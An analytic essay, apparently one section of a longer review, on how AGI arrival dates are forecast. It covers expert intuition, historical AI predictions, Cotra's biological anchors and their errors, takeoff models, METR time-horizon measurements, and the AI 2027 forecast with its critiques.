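A language model did better after training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. Its accuracy on the full set of test pairs rose from about 52% to 77%, and it scored 64% on the 45 pairs the researchers judged. So useful cues exist, but the researchers, who had written fewer than 19 papers each on average, had probably not seen enough outcomes to learn them. This part of AI research seems to meet Kahneman and Klein's condition of regularity but not their condition of practice.

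Researchers who forecast benchmark scores a year ahead get clear feedback, because the scores are public, but they get it only once a year. Meanwhile, the leading models change and developers replace tests that have become too easy. Outsiders can plot the public scores as well as insiders can, so insiders' only advantage is whatever they know about unreleased models and about which tests their employers are trying to beat.

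The pace can also change. According to Sherburn, the taste of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and then about every three months. A forecaster whose intuition came from the earlier years would have missed this. But the same models' final scores on the same problems show no change of pace, so the forecaster would also have needed to know which measure to watch.

Forecasting the year of AGI meets almost none of the conditions. AGI arrives once, so nobody can practise predicting it, and someone who says "2045" may wait two decades for feedback. Experts also disagree about what would count as AGI. They don't always agree even about research close to their own. Anthropic built a test from 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, looking for cases where researchers agreed, and still estimates researchers' agreement with the test's answers at only 77%.

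Kahneman and Klein describe how experienced professionals can come to trust their long-term judgments too much. They get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, which makes them confident, while news of their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI researcher whose predictions about the next month are often right could easily carry that confidence over to predictions about 2045.

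A defender could answer that technology is more regular than politics, since computer chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades. That may make AGI easier to forecast than wars, but it does not give anyone a trained intuition about an event nobody has seen. A regular trend is a better reason to write the trend down and calculate from it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgments with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. But the formulas came from many similar cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for AGI, so their record does not show that a written model of AGI would be accurate either.

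### Sixty years of AI predictions

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had already applied Shanteau's criteria to AI in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They found that only one criterion clearly favoured predicted dates, which is that people expect some of them to be wrong. They considered feedback the key issue, and the dates did badly on it.

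They then looked at 95 dated predictions made from 1950 to 2012. Those with dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Over a third had AI arriving 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Careful forecasters would also produce this pattern if they assumed that AI had the same chance of arriving each year. But the pattern suggests that the field had learned little from decades of experience about how far it had to go.

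The paper also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, which would be strong evidence against tacit knowledge. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how a prediction was made rather than who made it, so some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by group. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, other AI researchers in 27%, and people outside AI and futurism in 13%. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ, though we can't tell from these figures which group was right.

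Two of the paper's case studies bear more directly on whether experience helps. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Some of them had built working computers or programming languages, so they knew first-hand what machines could do, but their forecast was badly wrong. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure.

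Fractionated expertise may explain this. The Dartmouth group had worked mostly on mathematical and logical problems, where computers were already impressive, so they had little idea how hard language would be. Two famous cases are too few to show how much experience helps forecasters in general.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which needs only effort and resources, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but according to the paper they do this well only when they are not directly involved in the project. That exception counts against the view that the people closest to the work know best. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. The paper's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. By 2014 mathematicians had worked on it for more than a century, but they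 could not tell from that history when a proof would come.

They advised experts to break the problem into parts. An experienced researcher may have no feel for the year AGI will arrive but a good sense of what a larger experiment will cost or how often a certain kind of method fails. Experts can enter those judgments into an explicit model, so that others can see how much the date depends on them.

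### What the reply predicts

If practitioners' tacit knowledge helps them forecast, AI researchers should predict AI progress better than outsiders do, and their advantage should be largest on questions closest to their own work. Someone who trains language models should be most accurate about the next language model results, less accurate about robots, and least accurate about when companies will replace their accountants with AI. Staff at AI labs should predict better than academics when knowledge of unreleased models helps, and lose much of that advantage once the models are released.

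Researchers' lead over outsiders should also shrink as forecasts look further ahead, because researchers got most of their feedback from short projects. If outsiders using public data predict next year's results just as well, there is little reason to defer to researchers about AGI. Even if researchers do better, their experience could count for much in forecasting a date decades away only if they also did better on forecasts five or ten years out.

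## Forecasts built on computing power

Some forecasters write their models down, and the best known of these starts from computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out each step from measurable trends to a date, and shared the spreadsheet so that readers could change the numbers. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Because the steps are public, others have been able to work out which of her inputs were wrong.

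Cotra forecast "transformative AI" (TAI) rather than AGI. She meant a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Her calculation estimates only when somebody could afford the computation to train such a model, because she treated computation as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to the report, gives two of the reasons. Many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power, and models had been improving predictably as they grew.

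### How much computation a brain takes

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many FLOP it would take to train TAI. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so she estimated how much computation it takes to make a brain. She used several methods, which she called anchors.

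The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what training GPT-3 took. Cotra thought this was far too low, because inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and because some company would probably have built TAI already if it cost so little. She raised the anchor by a factor of about 1,000, gave less probability to amounts that companies could already afford, and ended with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP.

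The largest anchor is the computation done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. She also assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶, or 10⁴¹ FLOP.

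Cotra put most of her weight on anchors that combine the brain with what researchers know about training neural networks. She assumed a network that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times as much as the brain, and that has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training compute is then:

FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

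Cotra estimated the number of data points from experiments on existing networks, which suggested that the data a network needs grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. The seconds per data point, which she called the "effective horizon length", were much harder to estimate. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It takes about a second for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to master a new profession. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Training with a horizon a million times longer requires a million times more computation.

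The genome anchor keeps the network's speed but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra then assigned a weight to each anchor:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
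| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

These weights are judgments. Cotra wrote that they depended on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra had more data on how fast computation was becoming affordable. She assumed that its price would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these rates make "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grow about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the anchors, they gave about an 8% chance that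 TAI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows which inputs matter most. Suppose AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training runs, and the supply grows at a constant rate. The wait in years is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is 10 ÷ 0.477, or about 21 years, if the supply triples each year, and 10 years if it grows tenfold. The table also gives the wait for requirements three orders of magnitude lower and higher.

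| Extra effective compute needed | Wait at 3-fold growth a year | Wait at 10-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 orders of magnitude | 15 years | 7 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 21 years | 10 years |
| 13 orders of magnitude | 27 years | 13 years |

If computing power grows 3-fold a year, a forecaster who is wrong about the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 misses the date by about six years. One who expects 3-fold growth when it is really 10-fold misses by eleven years. So a forecaster who knows little about brains can still get a useful date if the growth rate is right. But the medians of Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, which is 27 years of growth at the slower rate.

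### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she had set a lower threshold for TAI. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything remote workers do, including scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. That would take a smaller model and a shorter horizon.

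Cotra also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were faster, large companies got them at a discount, and developers used them more efficiently. At her growth rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years.

She did count some evidence about machine learning, such as faster progress on certain benchmarks than forecasters had expected. But she did not directly raise the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed, although a reader pointed out that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

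In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander identifies Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress as her biggest error. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year, or threefold. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that a 2019 system needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to reach the same score, a gain of about 72% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can aim directly at a simple image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet test a method on a transformative model. She warned readers that she had done "very little research" on the subject.

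Alexander thinks she should have adjusted the number upwards. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for an old image benchmark, but many remained for the most advanced models.

Alexander's explanation is correct but incomplete, because algorithms account for only a little over half of the error in the growth rate. His rounded figures for Cotra's assumptions imply about 2.4-fold growth in effective compute a year, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold. He writes that she expected 3.6-fold, but that is the measured growth in physical computation alone. In the ten-orders-of-magnitude example, Cotra's rates give a wait of 26 years and the measured rates give 10. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the wait to 13 years, and correcting only the growth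 in physical computation shortens it to 15.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Cotra, because her slower rates began only in 2025. She expected spending to rise quickly before then, and if anything her forecast of $1 billion was too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of early 2025, cost about $400 million.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had more or less settled on a respectable date in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep that date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do this, since only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter answered that the 2022 update shortened her timeline by changing about five other things, so the model left her plenty of freedom. Cotra had attributed those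 changes mostly to thinking and conversation "rather than updates from events in the world".

Kokotajlo's experience supports the commenter on this point. He went through the same spreadsheet when it was new, changed each parameter to the value he thought most accurate, and got a median of around 2030. So in 2020 two careful people could use the same model and get dates twenty years apart. This doesn't show that Cotra worked backwards from a date, and the commenter admitted that the suspicion was hard to disprove.

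### Models in which AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's 2020 model, progress follows fixed trends regardless of how capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson also replaced the single threshold with a gradual rise in the share of tasks AI can automate. His central estimate was that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and reaching 100% would take four more. The model originally gave a date of about 2040 for full automation of the economy.

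Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put newer measurements into Davidson's model. Raising the growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moved the date to late 2034. He then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. That estimate lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028. Crox's average across faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

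The faster growth rate comes from data, but the 2.5% is a guess that Crox admits is "hard to ground empirically". That guess lowered the requirement about 5,000-fold. Comparing with existing AI instead of brains seems like an improvement, but Crox still had to judge how much progress existing AI had made.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, also simulates the economy. It calculates how much investors would put into chips and research if they anticipated the profits from automation, rather than extending a spending trend, and how the resulting automation would affect economic growth. Users still have to specify how much effective compute it would take to automate every task.

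### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, in which just over 30 superforecasters answered questions that resembled some of the inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model without changing its compute requirement.

The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5. They expected spending on the largest training run to start at $35 million in 2024, which real spending had passed by 2023, and to double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, though their question was only about image recognition. These inputs put the chance that TAI would be affordable at about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100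 in Hadshar's table, and moved the median to about 2090. The slower growth in spending made the most difference.

The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model gave a 35% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2070, but when asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75% chance that it would arrive by then. The survey counted TAI as having arrived once the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, which is not quite what Cotra's model measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the superforecasters did not believe enough computation would produce TAI. Forecasters who disagree about whether it would could give dates decades apart even if they agreed on every trend in chips, spending and algorithms.

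### The step from computing power to intelligence

Yudkowsky attacked the biological anchors method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He doubted that comparisons with biology could show how much computation a machine would need, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that a quick estimate can work surprisingly well when each part is roughly right. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But the method fails if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes and has no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

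Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. The essay compares this to an economist who forecasts sensible growth but also gives a 10% chance each to the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Nobody would trust the rest of that forecast just because the extremes cancel out.

The analogy is too harsh, since Cotra's middle anchors do not depend on worms, and she included evolution partly as a generous upper estimate. A more serious problem is that the anchors have little to do with the state of machine learning. In a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra judged the efficiency of AI relative to the brain using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These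 comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, even though machine learning would have been in a completely different state.

The anchors also yield few predictions that anyone can check before AGI arrives. By Cotra's estimate, the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. In the 2022 update, she asked "How good at coding would a mouse be" if people had bred it to write code, and said she did not know what the comparison implied for the next few years.

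Relying on brain size can even make a forecast later when training becomes more efficient. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers got better results from the same amount of computation by training smaller models on more data. Cotra had fixed the size of her network in advance, so in her forecast the finding meant that TAI would need more data than she had thought, which pushed the date back. Several readers objected that a more efficient way to train good models should make the date earlier.

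The usual defence is that the method was meant to set limits on the date, not to give an exact one. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful for this purpose. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force route to TAI, so the date when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit, and a better method could only bring TAI sooner. This is a reasonable way to use the report, but it works only if brute force would succeed at all. Cotra also went beyond it by adopting the forecasting model's median, more or less, as her own.

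A better defence is that people can correct an assumption once it is stated. The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic of the report, noticed how thin the evidence on algorithms was. Hobbhahn's 2022 *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* replaced Cotra's figure with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years. That was closer but still too slow, since threefold yearly progress means halving about every seven and a half months. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident.

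The compute requirement is harder to correct than the growth rates, but parts of it can be tested as training runs grow. GPT-4.5 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and at threefold progress a year, the algorithms of early 2025 were over 100 times as efficient as those of 2020. GPT-4.5 therefore used the equivalent of at least 10²⁸ FLOP in Cotra's terms, the median of her lifetime anchor, and did not transform the economy. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs would pass the median for a horizon of seconds to minutes in about 2029, and the median for minutes to days in about 2031. If the resulting systems did not transform the economy either, anyone using Cotra's model would have to give more weight to the anchors that require more compute, and so forecast a later date.

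## Forecasts built on task length and automated AI research

Cotra could measure how fast computing power was growing, but she had to estimate what that power would make possible from loose comparisons with brains. Since March 2025, forecasters have been able to start instead from a measurement of what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and uses those times to work out the length of task each AI can complete. This length has grown so steadily that many people extend the trend to forecast a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed and most thoroughly criticized models of this kind.

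### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out which of four files is a script takes a person three seconds, writing a program to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

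Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. AIs succeed less often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each AI's record:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h and β are numbers fitted to that AI, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, which is h × e^(−1.39/β). For the AIs in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

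The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single AI's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every AI's horizon together.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third,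 and had mixed results on the rest.

### AI systems that have outgrown the tasks

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, reported that horizons on the new set were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

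The longest tasks have the weakest data. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, and the trend depends on which tasks the set includes. In February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged that prediction much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

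In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a task length of around 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. As of October, no newer AI had been added. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. So the trend is least certain for the newest systems, which forecasters most want to extrapolate from.

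METR lists other limits. Its human testers had no background knowledge of each task, like new employees. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AIs' results matched the contractors' times more closely. The tasks are also tidier than most work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to study other activities, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

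Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measurements show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people who attempted them were a small, biased sample. That is too strong a conclusion about the trend. If METR's times were ten times too long for every task, the growth rate would be the same, and any forecast date would move by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. An error that grew with the length of the task would matter more, because it would also change the growth rate.

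Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a somewhat similar error. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard, so an AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours will follow the same pattern, and forecasts of automated coding depend on much longer tasks.

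Records of actual work show far shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the gap stayed at 40-fold, a forecaster who ignored it would be 5.3 doublings, or two to three years, too early.

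Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose slowly between June and October. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This suggests that agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

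### From a trend to a date

Suppose the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and that a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a working month of 167 hours. That is 54 times as long, and log₂ 54 is about 5.75 doublings. The wait is 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 23 months if it doubles every four. Naam puts the starting horizon at 4 hours, which would bring these dates forward by only one to three months. The choice of target matters much more:

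| Target | Doublings from May 2026 | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success (starting from 16 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| One working month, 80% success | 5.75 | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.3 | October 2031 | June 2029 |
| 125 working years, 80% success | 16.3 | November 2035 | October 2031 |

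Two forecasters can both predict October 2031 and still disagree about how long a task horizon AI needs to replace programmers and how fast that horizon doubles. One might think a one-year horizon is enough and expect slow doublings, while the other might think it takes 125 years and expect fast ones.

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month at 50% success, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate the effect of a higher bar. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get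 longer, and its 99% horizon is one 69th of its 50% horizon. Requiring 99% success would then add about six doublings, or two to three and a half years. The true delay may be longer, because METR found a bigger gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the roughly threefold gap this rule predicts.

People also fail at long tasks, so another way to measure AI progress is to find the task length above which people are more reliable than AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates that this length was doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period, and that AI would match people at all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. But this length is where the reliability curves for people and AI cross, and if the curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one changes the estimated length a lot.

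None of these targets is AGI, because they mostly concern software. To forecast AGI, a forecaster also has to explain what happens once AI can write software as well as people do. The AI Futures Project expects such AI to speed up AI research.

### AI 2027's two routes to an automated coder

The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic used two methods. The first extended METR's trend. They started from the current 80% horizon and doubling time, chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and added time for whatever METR's tasks leave out. They also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. They ran many simulations, each with different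 values for the uncertain inputs.

The second method, called "benchmarks plus gaps", begins with a test that resembles the work in question. The usual choice is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that take a person about eight hours each. The forecaster extrapolates scores to estimate when AI will match the best people on the test, then lists what would still separate that AI from one that could replace research engineers. It might be unable to handle longer projects or very large codebases, need quicker feedback than real research provides, or be too slow or expensive. The forecaster estimates how long each gap would take to close at the current pace, adds time for gaps nobody has thought of, and shortens the total because AI will be helping with the research.

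This argument is attractive because it accounts for the difference between tests and real work. It also improves as researchers build harder tests, because each one lets them measure part of a gap. But most of the waiting time comes from the gaps, for which there is little data. Even according to one version of the argument from before *AI 2027*, someone with strong intuitions about long timelines could expect the gaps to take many years, and the data would not come close to refuting that view.

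A critic of that version argued that its dates are too early. Companies aim their training at whatever they can measure, so test scores improve faster than the abilities that tests miss, and the gaps consist of those abilities. Using the speed of progress on tests to estimate how fast the gaps will close is therefore likely to give too short a time. The critic said that AI already did better than they did on coding tests but could not do their job for even an hour without constant help.

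AI has improved a great deal since then, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Even benchmark progress, the measurable part of the method, was hard to forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen both overestimated progress on RE-Bench in a 2025 forecasting contest, and it was their worst question relative to other forecasters.

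*AI 2027* then estimates that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, and that better AI researchers would follow and speed it up further. With this acceleration, the scenario goes from automated coding to AI that surpasses people at everything in about a year.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast, after going through its code. Titotal's main target was the shape of the curve. In a large share of the simulations, the horizon grew "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take:

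T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

With a first doubling of four and a half months, ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take 40. The curve reaches an infinite horizon at 45 months, so choosing it all but guarantees a forecast of a superhuman coder within four years, whatever horizon such a coder needs.

The forecast date also depends so little on the current horizon that the forecast is barely an extrapolation of METR's measurements. On this curve, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 37 months. Starting from 15 milliseconds would take about 43 months, even though an AI with that horizon would be useless. If each doubling took the same time, the lower starting point would delay the date by six years.

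*AI 2027* gives two reasons for expecting doublings to get faster. METR's data showed faster growth from 2024, and each doubling may require fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, but going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones might require learning something new. Kwa and colleagues note that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. If AI is ever to match people at tasks of every length, the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but this does not show that the bend has begun, or that 10% is the right amount.

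Titotal also found that the curve fitted the past badly. By Kwa and colleagues' figures, the horizon grew from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes in six years. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the one before and the latest took four and a half months, that growth would have taken about eight years. A recent start to the acceleration would explain the mismatch, but the evidence for the curve would then be a handful of AIs released since 2024. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes even that evidence harder to interpret, because some of the apparent acceleration could come from AIs crossing the range where 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard.

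The model's second source of acceleration was its assumption that AI was already speeding up research and would do so more each year. Another critic, who reran parts of the code, concluded that no input besides this assumption and the superexponential curve made a meaningful difference to the result. This critic also objected that the model counted the same evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, that alone could explain why horizons had been growing faster since 2024, so the faster growth could not also support a superexponential curve. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct, since doublings could get easier even if research never sped up. Both effects could exist, but the same few data points cannot show how large each one is.

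Progress was slightly slower than the fastest curve. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while a superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph would reach four hours by the end of the year. By Naam's figures, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026.

### The authors' defence and their new model

Lifland agreed that the model would ideally have had a better structure, more justification and more tests of the effect of removing parts of it. But he argued that forecasting AGI is important, and that nobody can account for all the relevant factors without estimating some by intuition. Publishing the estimates in a model makes the reasoning easier to inspect than a vague justification would. He pointed out that intelligence analysts and superforecasters also rely on intuitive estimates, often usefully.

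This is a good reason to publish such a model, but a weaker reason to believe its dates. The critic who had rerun the code did not object to publishing such models, but thought the authors should have put the assumptions that decided the result in the main text rather than in appendices. Few readers who saw the forecast in the New York Times would have known how much it depended on the shape of one curve. Another critic said that people whose intuitions cannot distinguish a median of 40 from one of 50 should report the whole range. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs precisely, but thought the work was valuable mainly because it gave people a framework for thinking about the question.

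In December 2025 the group replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. In this model, the time horizon grows with effective compute rather than with time, so its growth slows if investment slows. It grows until it reaches the level the user has chosen for an "automated coder". Meanwhile, AI adds to the supply of coding labour, which lets researchers run experiments faster. Experiments also need computing power, so extra coding labour helps less and less when chips are scarce. The model calculates total research effort by multiplying the rate of experiments by research taste, which is how much researchers learn from each experiment. That effort improves algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which lengthens the time horizon again.

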